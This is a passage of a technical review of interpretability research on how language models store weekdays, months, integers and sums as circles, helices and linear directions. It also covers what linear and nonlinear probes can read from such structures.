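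Circles are also less common than these examples suggest. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect validation accuracy, only 34.31% had circular embeddings. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. However, some of the networks that failed the test for circularity may also have contained circles. The test required each of the first four principal components to be almost a pure wave, but principal component analysis can mix the waves of two circles of similar size.

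### What a linear probe reads from a circle

Suppose a layer stores only the weekday, as one of seven equally spaced points on a circle. A seven-way linear classifier can identify the day perfectly. It gives day c the score cos(2π(r − c)/7), where r is the actual day. This score is a weighted sum of the point's two coordinates.

Regression on the day number does much worse. For T equally spaced points numbered in order, the number has variance (T² − 1)/12, of which the best linear function of the two coordinates explains 1/(2 sin²(π/T)). Dividing the second by the first gives

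R² = 6 / ((T² − 1) sin²(π/T))

This R² is 0.66 for weekdays and 0.63 for months, and it approaches 6/π², or 0.61, for long cycles. A researcher who saw only this score might conclude that the network stores the day in a noisy or partly nonlinear form. A linear regression that predicts the cosine and sine of the day's angle from the same activations would give an R² of 1.

A linear probe can also answer some yes-or-no questions about the day but not others. Saturday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle, so one straight line separates them from the other days, but no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

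A polynomial probe needs degree 5 to separate odd from even digits on a circle. If θ is a digit's angle, its parity (1 for even, −1 for odd) is cos 5θ, which equals 16x⁵ − 20x³ + 5x, where x = cos θ. Polynomials of degree 4 or less in the two coordinates contain only waves of frequency 4 or less, and none of these is correlated with cos 5θ on the ten points. Linear and quadratic regressions on parity therefore both have an R² of 0. A carefully placed line could still classify six of the ten digits correctly, and a quadratic curve seven, but logistic regression would not find either, because linear and quadratic functions of the coordinates are uncorrelated with parity.

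The remainder after division by 5 is just as hard to read, because digits with the same remainder, such as 2 and 7, are on opposite sides of the circle.

| Points on one circle | Target | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weekdays | Which day | 100% accuracy |
| Seven weekdays | Weekend or not | 100% accuracy |
| Seven weekdays | Day number | R² = 0.66 |
| Ten digits | Which digit | 100% accuracy |
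| Ten digits | Odd or even | R² = 0 |
| Ten digits | Remainder after division by 5 | R² = 0 |

A linear probe can thus identify the digit perfectly but fail on two quantities that the digit determines. It can read parity perfectly if the network also stores a component with period 2, which is a single direction with one value for even digits and another for odd ones.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) probed a 300-million-parameter transformer's embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 for remainders. The probes' scores, measured by Cohen's κ (0% for guessing, 100% for a perfect probe), were 96.1% for division by 2, 85.4% for division by 10 and 63.5% for division by 5, or accuracies of about 98%, 87% and 71%. The low score for 5 is surprising because a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5. A possible explanation is that much of the information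 lies on a ten-point circle, where numbers with the same remainder modulo 5 are on opposite sides.

Fu and colleagues also show that periodic structure does not guarantee a readable remainder. Researchers often look for circles by taking the Fourier transform of the embeddings across all numbers and checking for a spike at the relevant period. Fu and colleagues prove that the power at period T and its harmonics is proportional to the variance between the average embeddings of the T remainder classes. A spike therefore means that the averages differ, but it does not measure how far individual numbers scatter around them.

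Their proof uses an example with a single coordinate:

e(n) = A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋

The last term counts how many whole cycles come before n. If B is small, numbers with the same remainder form tight groups. If B is larger than (T − 1)A, the classes alternate along the line, and no ten-way linear classifier can predict the last digit of 1,000 numbers with more than 10.9% accuracy. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases.

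This also happened in a trained LSTM, an older recurrent design. It had more power at period 10 than the transformer trained on the same text, but linear probes could not read its remainders better than chance. Even the counts of how often each number occurs in the training text have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

(Fu and colleagues also state that, without any power at period T, no linear probe can beat chance. This is slightly too strong for accuracy. In the XOR example, the two class averages are equal, but a line still classifies three of the four cases correctly.)

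### Weekdays and months in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for circles in models trained on ordinary text. They first had to define when a feature is truly multi-dimensional and not just several simpler features side by side. By their definition, a feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions:

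- **Separable.** The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- **Mixture.** The feature's distribution combines two that never overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. An example is a code that gives each breed of dog its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if it is neither separable into independent parts nor a mixture. A continuous circle qualifies because its two coordinates depend on each other however it is rotated, and no straight line contains more than two of its points. Seven exact points on a circle, one for each weekday, would not strictly qualify, because a line through any two of them contains 2/7 of the cases, which makes the feature a mixture. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how reducible a feature is. They acknowledge that a feature with values between the weekdays would fit the definition better.

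To find candidate multi-dimensional features, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. They grouped vectors that point in similar directions and tested each group for irreducibility. In GPT-2, they found ordered circles for weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. They found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features and do not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

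The next experiment tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 weekday and 143 month questions correctly. GPT-2 got only 8 weekday and 10 month questions right, even though it has the circles.

Engels and colleagues fitted a circular probe to Mistral's and Llama's activations at the day or month in the question. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about that day. When they moved the activation to points throughout the plane, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

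These edits are good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle, but they take place before the addition, so they do not show that the models add by rotating around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, when asked for the month six months after August, instead computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

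The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, at the last token of the question. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. When they copied activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer with the plain sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The copied activations distinguished 9 from 21, which would be the same point on a circle of months because both correspond to September.

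### Do circles come from the data or from the task?

If a model does not add by rotating around its circle of months, it may have the circle for another reason. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that such a circle can arise from word statistics alone. The researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, then trained a network to compress each record into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct it. The twelve month names formed a circle, although the network never had to calculate with dates.

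The months form a circle because neighbouring months often appear in the same passages. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the main patterns of variation across the twelve months are cosine and sine waves. Plotting each month's weight in the two slowest waves gives a circle. The researchers got a circle from word counts alone, without a network.

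The network can use one word to help reconstruct another by placing related words in similar directions. For example, "December" is evidence for "Christmas". The months overlapped in the compressed activations, but a linear decoder still recovered them with an R² of 0.98. The months no longer formed a circle when the network had enough dimensions to give each one its own direction.

This explanation cannot account for the circles in modular addition, where each pair of numbers appears only once and no two numbers are correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* therefore distinguishes two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something, such as the word "January", is present, and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature is a number that a linear regression can read, such as the cosine of an angle or a city's longitude. Presence-coding features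 form circles only if the data contain the right correlations and the network has to compress them. For value-coding features, the circle is just the plot of a cosine against a sine.

The researchers tested value-coding by deleting directions from the embedding of a modular addition network. When they kept only the directions for the relevant cosines and sines and replaced the rest, over 90% of the dimensions, with their average, accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. Deleting only the cosine and sine directions reduced accuracy to 3%.

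Probes alone cannot determine which kind of feature the weekdays are. Seven points on a circle satisfy both definitions, since a classifier can identify the day and a regression can recover its cosine. In the month experiments by Feucht and colleagues, the model adds without using the angle, which weakens the case for value-coding. The other way to test for value-coding is to check whether positions between the points, such as one between Monday and Tuesday, are meaningful to the model, as they should be if it uses the angle as a quantity.

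### What lies between two weekdays?

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that Mistral 7B's circle for days of the week also represents time within a day. "Very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday on the circle, and "very late on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Wednesday.

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that the shifts represent time. Exact clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekday circle.

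Interventions gave the same result. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in the "late minus early" direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

They also tested whether intermediate positions represent uncertainty between two days, using sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentences became less certain, the activations moved along the spoke of one of the two days towards the centre of the circle, rather than around the circle towards the other day. If all seven days are equally common, a linear probe in this plane could fail to detect how certain a sentence is, as one did with "country" in the BlueDot puzzle.

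In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday seemed widely scattered across the plane. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven weekdays in turn into the same passage and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The typical scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, without rotating them towards one another.

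The last test by Gupta and colleagues measured how much the rest of the network responds to small changes. Moving steadily around the circle at layer 2 had little effect near a weekday and a large effect between weekdays, so the output changed in steps. An earlier experiment had found smooth changes, but its edits were at layer 28, so close to the output that later layers had little chance to turn smooth changes into steps. Gupta and colleagues treat the step pattern cautiously because part of it comes from the output scores for the weekday names, and because researchers do not yet know how reliably low sensitivity marks the activations that a model normally produces.

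The experiments on time, uncertainty and web text are stronger evidence that the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B consists of seven separate states. We can infer less from them about cyclic quantities in general, because weekdays are already discrete. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous quantities such as colour to future work.

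## How do language models store integers and their sums?

Integers grow in size while their digits repeat, so a network could store them on a line, on circles, or on both. Researchers have reported all three. Much of the disagreement comes from whether they trained their probes to predict a number's approximate size, one of its digits, or its exact value.

### The size of a number

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. A linear probe predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number from the activation at its last digit. The predictions correlated closely with the true values, and R² was high at every layer. But fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the number.

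These results are compatible because R² compares the errors with the spread of the data. If the nine digit lengths are equally common and numbers of each length are uniformly distributed, a probe that detects only the number of digits would reach an R² of 0.99. Even with an R² of 0.9999, a typical error would be 6%, and only about 13% of predictions would be within 1% of the true value. In LLaMA-2's first layer, the predictions fell into bands, one for each digit length.

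Zhu and colleagues also trained an MLP probe with 256 hidden units and found no clear advantage over the linear probe. This supports the view that the model encodes the logarithm of a number linearly. It is little evidence about how the model encodes digits, because getting the last digit of a long number right hardly changes the squared error of the logarithm.

One experiment tested whether Mistral uses the direction that predicts its answer by adding that direction to the activations while the model solved four-digit additions. At layers 14 to 19, this increased the answer in 73% of cases. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the result shows that the direction affects the size of the answer, but not that it sets the exact value.

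Another of their experiments suggests that the model handles digits separately. When they replaced the activation at the 6 in 5678 + 1234 with one from a 9, the answer changed from 6912 to 7212, as if the first number were 5978. A probe at the 3 in 1234 can read the value 123, but replacing that activation also changes the answer as if only the 3 had changed.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, measured how precisely a linear probe can recover a number's size. In short synthetic questions, a single projection of Mistral's activations recovered numbers with a median error of 2.3%, or about 13 for 570. In scientific papers, the median error was 19.06%, and R² fell from over 0.998 to 0.51.

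The projection works for both ordinary and scientific notation (such as 5.7 × 10²), but only if the probe is trained on both. A probe trained only on ordinary notation had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary notation. The authors did not run a nonlinear baseline, but they suggest trying a small neural network on the scientific papers, where the model may store different kinds of number along different directions.

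The projection is too noisy to rank numbers that differ by less than about 15%. A separate linear classifier applied at the end of the question identified the larger number with over 90% accuracy, but the models themselves answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), log size explains 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between the activations of different numbers, and the number of digits explains 8% to 15%. The paper argues that numbers lie on a logarithmic curve that is straight enough locally for linear probes to work. It presents this as reconciling logarithmic geometry with the results of Zhu and colleagues, but there was little to reconcile because their probes already predicted logarithms.

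### The digits of a number

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began by examining the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. A model that stored only a noisy estimate of a number's size would more often miss by 1 or 2.

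Comparisons showed a similar pattern. Levy and Geva asked Llama which of two numbers was larger when they differed in a single digit. It was wrong in 6% of cases when the units digit differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds, although a given difference in the hundreds digit separates the numbers by a hundred times as much as the same difference in the units digit.

They then wrote the numbers up to 2,000 in different bases and trained a circular probe for each digit. A prediction counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives the average accuracy from layer 3 onwards.

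| Base | Angle between neighbouring digits | Digits in 1,999 | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 11 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 72° | 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 40° | 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 36° | 4 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 33° | 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2000 | 0.18° | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The most convincing comparison is between bases 9, 10 and 11. They need the same number of digits and almost the same precision, but the probe works only in base 10. Base 5 may do fairly well because 5 divides 10, so the last three digits in base 5 depend only on the last three decimal digits. Base 2 has the same property, but the probe has to get eleven digits right.

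The failure in base 2000 is weaker evidence that the models do not store whole values, because a correct reading there requires an angle accurate to within 0.09 degrees, compared with 18 degrees for a decimal digit.

Levy and Geva also tried linear probes, which showed similar trends but were less accurate. They did not report an MLP baseline. Fu and colleagues found that probes can recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, even for numbers that span several tokens. The remainder after division by 10 is the units digit, so a linear classifier can recover at least this digit in these models.

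To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva flipped the sign of both coordinates of one digit's circle, which should add 5 to the digit (modulo 10). For example, flipping the tens digit in "375 + 0 =" should give 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A linear edit aimed at a specific number succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The model seems to use the circles, but the low success rate suggests that it also has other copies of the number.

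### Putting a line and circles together

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a shape that includes both size and digits. They studied three models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B) on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J's activations for different numbers, the main direction of variation was close to a straight line, and a Fourier transform showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100 and modelled the activation for a number a as

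h = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The matrix C has one column for the line and two for each of the four circles. A line combined with one circle gives an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring, and the paper also calls the version with four circles a helix.

On the helix, 37 has one angle for each period, which is the fraction of a turn left over after dividing 37 by that period. For period 10, 37/10 is 3.7 turns, which leaves 0.7 of a turn, or 252°. The cosine of 252° is −0.31 and the sine is −0.95. The other angles are 180° for period 2, 144° for period 5 and 133.2° for period 100. The table compares the coordinates of 37 with those of 38 and 47.

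| Component | 37 | 38 | 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 37 | 38 | 47 |
| Period 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| Period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Period 100 | (−0.68, 0.73) | (−0.73, 0.68) | (−0.98, 0.19) |

The numbers 37 and 38 are very close together on the circle with period 100 but on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. 37 and 47 have the same position on all three short circles, so only the line and the longest circle distinguish them. The line gives a number's rough size, the short circles give its units digit, and the longest circle helps determine its tens digit.

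As in modular addition, a model can add two numbers on these circles by adding their angles. For 37 + 25, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 252° and 180°, which add up to 432°, or 72° after subtracting a full turn. This is the position of 2, the units digit of 62. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 133.2° and 90°, which add up to 223.2°, the position of 62. No step computes a carry, so a model could add this way without a carry feature for a probe to find.

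Kantamneni and Tegmark also show why a line alone would not be accurate enough for addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997, and used positions on it to add. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80%. The variance of the numbers 0 to 99 is about 833, so an R² of 0.997 leaves an error variance of 2.5 for each number. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the sum of two numbers has an error variance of 5 and falls within half a unit of the true sum about 18% of the time.

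The test of whether GPT-J uses the helix was to run the model on one sum, replace the activation at the first number with an approximation of the activation for a different number, and measure how much the score of the sum with that other number rose. Each approximation had nine components, except the circles, which had eight.

| Replacement | Increase in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
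| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial curve | 3.09 |

The line adds little to the circles here. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility. For some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5 and integer division by 5, the helix did worse than the principal components, which suggests that the activations also contain other information about the numbers.

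When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was off by exactly 10 in more than 70% of cases. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final steps that turn the helix into an answer, because those steps also give high scores to numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct sum. The errors don't appear to come from missed carries, since answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits added up to 10 or more.

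They did not compare linear and nonlinear probes. Although the helix is curved, a linear probe can read each of its coordinates, so the helix alone gives no reason to expect nonlinear probes to outperform linear ones on sizes, cosines or sines.

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared how well several shapes fit activations at the equals sign in the same three models. They counted each combination of quantity and layer as a separate case. The best fit was a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, in 1,208 of 1,457 cases, and a torus, which combines two circles, in 230. The plain helix in this comparison had only one period, so the result does not show that a ribbon fits better than the four-period helix.

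Kumar and colleagues then tested whether each shape belongs to the quantity they had probed or to a related one. They deleted the directions of related quantities and refitted the shapes. They attributed a shape to the probed quantity only if the shape's advantage over a smooth curve increased after the deletion. This happened in 19% of 1,330 cases, and in none of the 217 cases for carries and answer digits.

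Under this strict rule, a shape that weakens but remains after the deletion does not count as owned. Some failures were also inevitable in multiplication, because the product of the two units digits determines the units digit of the answer. The directions that separate the answer digits therefore lie within those that separate the products, so deleting the product directions removes the answer directions too.

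Kumar and colleagues' test for whether a quantity is decodable at all is easier to pass, because it requires only that the average activations for different values differ by more than expected by chance. Without preprocessing, 89% of cases met this condition. Passing the test does not guarantee that a linear probe can decode the quantity, as with the LSTM that Fu and colleagues studied. Kumar and colleagues did not run a nonlinear probe.

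### Sinusoidal probes

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tried to recover exact values from the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. They used models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which have one token for each of these numbers. This makes testing harder because each number has only one embedding. If 42 is left out of training, for example, an ordinary classifier has no weights for it.

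Their sinusoidal probe gets around this by computing the weights for each number from sine and cosine waves. The score of a number n is

score(n) = (A·s(n)) · (W·x)

where x is the embedding, s(n) lists the values of the waves at n, and training determines the matrices A and W. Once the probe has learned how the waves relate to the embeddings, it can also calculate a score for numbers it has not seen.

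This probe predicted the exact values of unseen numbers with near-perfect accuracy in almost every model, and did better than a linear regression, a regression on the logarithm and a probe using binary digits. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings.

Kadlčík and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the linear encoding that Zhu and colleagues reported. But for any n, the score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, so the sinusoidal probe is also a linear classifier. The waves only limit which weights it can use. The results show that one direction is not enough to recover exact values. This is unsurprising, because a regression needs an R² of roughly 0.999997 to round to the correct integer for about two thirds of the numbers from 0 to 999. Kadlčík and colleagues did not include an MLP, so we cannot calculate a probe gap.

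The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings hardly resemble waves. The probe did poorly on OLMo, but OLMo itself got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can add accurately without wave-like embeddings.

The researchers ran a small test of whether the wave pattern affects addition. They adjusted the embeddings of the four numbers that the probe decoded incorrectly in Llama 3 1B (0, 4, 977 and 999) to fit the waves. Errors on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

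*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the models' inner layers and to numbers in ordinary text. Its probe learns the frequency of each wave, but the probe's scores are still linear in the activation. For most layers, the probe identified unseen numbers with over 90% accuracy. In the smallest Llama model, a probe trained on one middle layer also worked on the others. Probes trained on ordinary text worked on arithmetic prompts, but the reverse did not work well.

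These results also do not show whether an MLP would do better, because the comparisons were only with linear regressions and other number codes. They do show that the choice of linear probe can change the conclusion. For numbers that span several tokens, the sinusoidal probe recovered the previous group of digits from the last token with 99% accuracy, while a general-purpose linear method that imitates the model's output step recovered it only about half the time.

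### When the sum becomes readable

*Addition in Four Movements* traced addition through the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B. It used linear probes at the last token before the answer, and applied the model's output step to each layer to see where the correct answer ranked first.

| Stage | Target | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the problem | Whether the form is a + b, b + a or a + a | Near 100% by layer 14 |
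| Computation | Carries | Rise from layer 14, near 100% by 19 |
| Computation | The sum, out of ten consecutive values | Sharp rise at layer 16, near 100% from 19 |
| Digits of the result | Each digit of the sum | High and stable after layer 28 |
| Output | Correct answer ranked first | Between 23 and 31, most often 30 |

The sum becomes readable before its digits, which is surprising because the sum determines them. The difference may come from how the paper tested the sum. Each probe had to distinguish only ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, and a direction that encodes size could do this. A probe for the units digit has to output 3 for 503, 613 and 983, so it needs a feature that repeats every ten numbers.

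The paper did not use nonlinear probes or a raw-input baseline. The missing baseline matters more because a linear probe on the two operands can recover both the sum and the carries. The rise between layers 14 and 19 could therefore mean that the operands reach the last token in those layers, even if the model adds them later.

Interventions on other models support a similar timeline. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy information about the two numbers to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 compute the helix that represents the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into the answer. In Mistral, Zhu and colleagues could change the answer by replacing activations at the number tokens before layer 14, but after layer 20 only replacements at the last token had much effect.

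### Probes that detect arithmetic errors

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) compared four probes on Gemma 2 2B. The model added two three-digit numbers, and each probe predicted the hundreds digit of the model's answer from the activations at the equals sign. Logistic, circular and MLP probes all reached about 92% accuracy in the last layers. A linear regression on the digit, rounded to the nearest whole number, did poorly at every layer.

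The logistic probe is linear and does as well as the MLP, so the paper doesn't show a large gap between linear and nonlinear probes. It could seem to because it calls only the regression a linear probe. The circle explains at least part of the regression's failure. Sums in this dataset start with a digit from 2 to 9. If these digits lie at their usual places on a ten-point circle, the best regression rounds to the correct digit for only four of the eight.

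Sun and colleagues also trained the probes to predict the hundreds digit of the correct answer. Accuracy was again above 90%, although the model was wrong on about half of the problems in the dataset. To test whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, the researchers checked whether the operands were already available at layer 5. MLP probes could predict each operand digit there with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes could predict the correct answer only from much later layers.

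This is good evidence that later layers contribute something. But the probes had only 560 training problems, and an MLP may need more than that to learn addition even when it can read the operands. Training the same MLP on the raw operands would show whether 560 are enough.

Sun and colleagues built an error detector that flags an answer when the two predictions disagree. This detector and most of their others classified the model's answers as right or wrong with over 90% accuracy. Detectors trained on plain sums were also about 85% accurate on the steps of written solutions to word problems. When the researchers had the model redo the steps that a detector flagged, the model corrected at most 11.8% of the mistakes among them.

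*The Shape of Addition* offers an explanation for why a model can get a digit wrong while its activations still contain information about the right one. It studied Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. Logistic probes on the last layer predicted the model's output digit with 98.8% accuracy, the column's raw sum (modulo 10) with 98.6%, the incoming carry with 96.8% and the correct digit with 94.9%.

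The paper proposes that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. If the columns to the right add up to 9, 9 and 9, Φ is 0.999 and the carry is 0, but if they add up to 9, 9 and 10, Φ and the carry are both 1. A little noise in the model's estimate of Φ could change the carry.

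This predicts that errors are common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare in between, which is what the researchers found. Their best fit has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and explains 80% of the variation in the error rate. With this much noise, the model would get the carry wrong about 16% of the time at Φ = 0.95, but almost never at 1.5. This evidence comes from the model's answers, so it does not depend on what a probe can compute.

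Moving activations from the average for one digit and carry towards the average for the next also changed the model's output digit. This is weaker evidence for a carry direction, because in the last layer any step from a typical "4" towards a typical "5" should make the model more likely to write 5.

The researchers then used one probe for the raw sum and another for Φ to correct the model's digits. This raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. Replacing a digit with the output of a probe that predicts the correct digit raised it almost as much, to 89.1%. In a related test, using both probes gave 86.7%. Most of the remaining errors came from the carry, since accuracy rose to 96.0% when the researchers supplied the true carry but only to 90.5% when they supplied the true raw sum.

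The weakest probe in this study predicted whether the model's digit was correct, with 82.4% accuracy. The paper attributes the low accuracy to a gradual transition between right and wrong answers. It could also be because the label depends on whether two digits agree, which is an XOR-like relation. Sun and colleagues' detectors can handle this relation because they compare two predictions or use an MLP. Their higher accuracy might reflect the type of probe, but they studied a different model on easier sums. Training a logistic probe and an MLP to predict correctness from the same activations would show whether the type of probe matters.

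## Do the intermediate steps of longer algorithms appear as linear features?

An algorithm that searches a graph or scans a long list has to remember more than a carry, such as which places it has yet to visit or the best result so far. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such quantities in small transformers they trained from scratch on ten tasks. Two are addition and multiplication of binary numbers, and five are graph problems, such as listing a network's points in the order a search would visit them. The other three are maximum subarray (finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum), activity selection (fitting as many activities as possible into a schedule without overlaps) and majority of majorities (taking the majority bit in each of four groups, then the majority of those four bits).

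### Features that come before the fall in loss

Naidu and colleagues did 18,544 training runs with different compute budgets. On six of the tasks, the loss barely improved over a wide range of budgets and then fell steeply. To find out whether the networks learned anything useful on this plateau, they chose one network size for each task and probed networks of that size at each budget.

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each network, token position and layer, using 10,000 problems that the network had not seen. They used logistic regression for yes-or-no features and linear regression for numbers. At each position, they kept the layer with the lowest training loss and tested its probe on 1,000 new problems. Networks with random weights served as the baseline.

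The probed features come from textbook algorithms. Breadth-first search, for example, keeps a queue of points that it has found but not yet visited. If A is linked to B and C, and B is linked to D, the queue holds B and C after the search visits A, and C and D after it visits B. The researchers trained a logistic probe for each point to predict whether that point is in the queue.

For maximum subarray, the textbook method is Kadane's algorithm. It goes through the list once and keeps the largest sum of any stretch that ends at the current number:

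mᵢ = kᵢ + max(0, mᵢ₋₁)

Here kᵢ is the current number and mᵢ is the "maximum ending here". For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the values of m are 3, −2, 4, 3 and 5. At the fourth number, m is −1 + max(0, 4) = 3. The largest is 5, the sum of 4, −1 and 2.

Naidu and colleagues call a feature "quiet" if a probe can read it before the loss falls, and "loud" if it becomes readable only during or after the fall.

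| Task | Feature | When it became readable |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication | Carry | Before the fall |
| Breadth-first search | Search queue | Before the fall |
| Breadth-first search | Adjacency list (the current point's neighbours) | Before the fall |
| Maximum subarray | Whether the previous number is negative | Before the fall |
| Maximum subarray | Maximum ending here | With the fall |
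| Activity selection | Start time that belongs to a finish time | With the fall |
| Addition | Next bit of the first operand | With the fall |

The division between loud and quiet features is less clean than the table suggests. The paper also plots adjacency lists among the loud features and includes the operand bit in its tests of quiet features. "Before the fall" mostly applies to early positions in a sequence, though in breadth-first search the later positions came first.

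In binary addition, a network can learn a feature without reducing its loss. The next bit of the answer is the XOR of the carry and the next bit of each operand. If the network has the carry but lacks one of the operand bits, the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The carry therefore reduces the loss only once the network also has both operand bits. Naidu and colleagues similarly suggest that the plateau occurs because the tasks are all-or-nothing.

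### How much of the work could the probe do?

The study's only baseline is a random network. This baseline does not measure how well a linear probe could predict each feature from the inputs, which varies greatly between features.

Three of the features (the operand bit, the start time and the sign of the previous number) are inputs that the network only has to move to another token. A probe that reads them shows that attention has fetched the right token, but not that the network has computed anything.

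The carry requires computation, but a linear probe can do it, as in decimal addition. The researchers probed for the carry at the token of the answer bit that the network had just written. If x and y are the operand bits in that column and z is the answer bit, then the column produces a carry exactly when

x + y − z ≥ 1

For example, if x is 1 and y is 0, an answer bit of 0 means that a carry came in, so a carry must also go out. The token already supplies z, so attention only has to fetch x and y, and a logistic probe can then compute the carry from the three bits. If a probe can read the carry on the plateau, that could therefore mean that the network had gathered the bits of the column without yet combining them.

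The search queue is stronger evidence. Suppose an unvisited point U links to exactly one of A and B, the search has visited exactly one of A and B, and U has no other visited neighbours. Then U is on the queue if and only if the one it links to is the one visited. This is the XOR pattern with the labels reversed, so no linear probe can recover it from a list of links and a list of visited points. If a linear probe can read the queue accurately, the network must have combined the two lists.

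For the maximum ending here, a linear regression on the list would already do well. At the second number, the feature is k₂ + max(0, k₁). If the numbers are independent and uniform from −9 to 9, k₂ has a variance of 30 and max(0, k₁) has a variance of 9.4, of which a straight line explains 7.5. The regression's R² is therefore 37.5/39.4, or 0.95. As the list grows, R² approaches

(1/2 − 2/π²) / (1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.82

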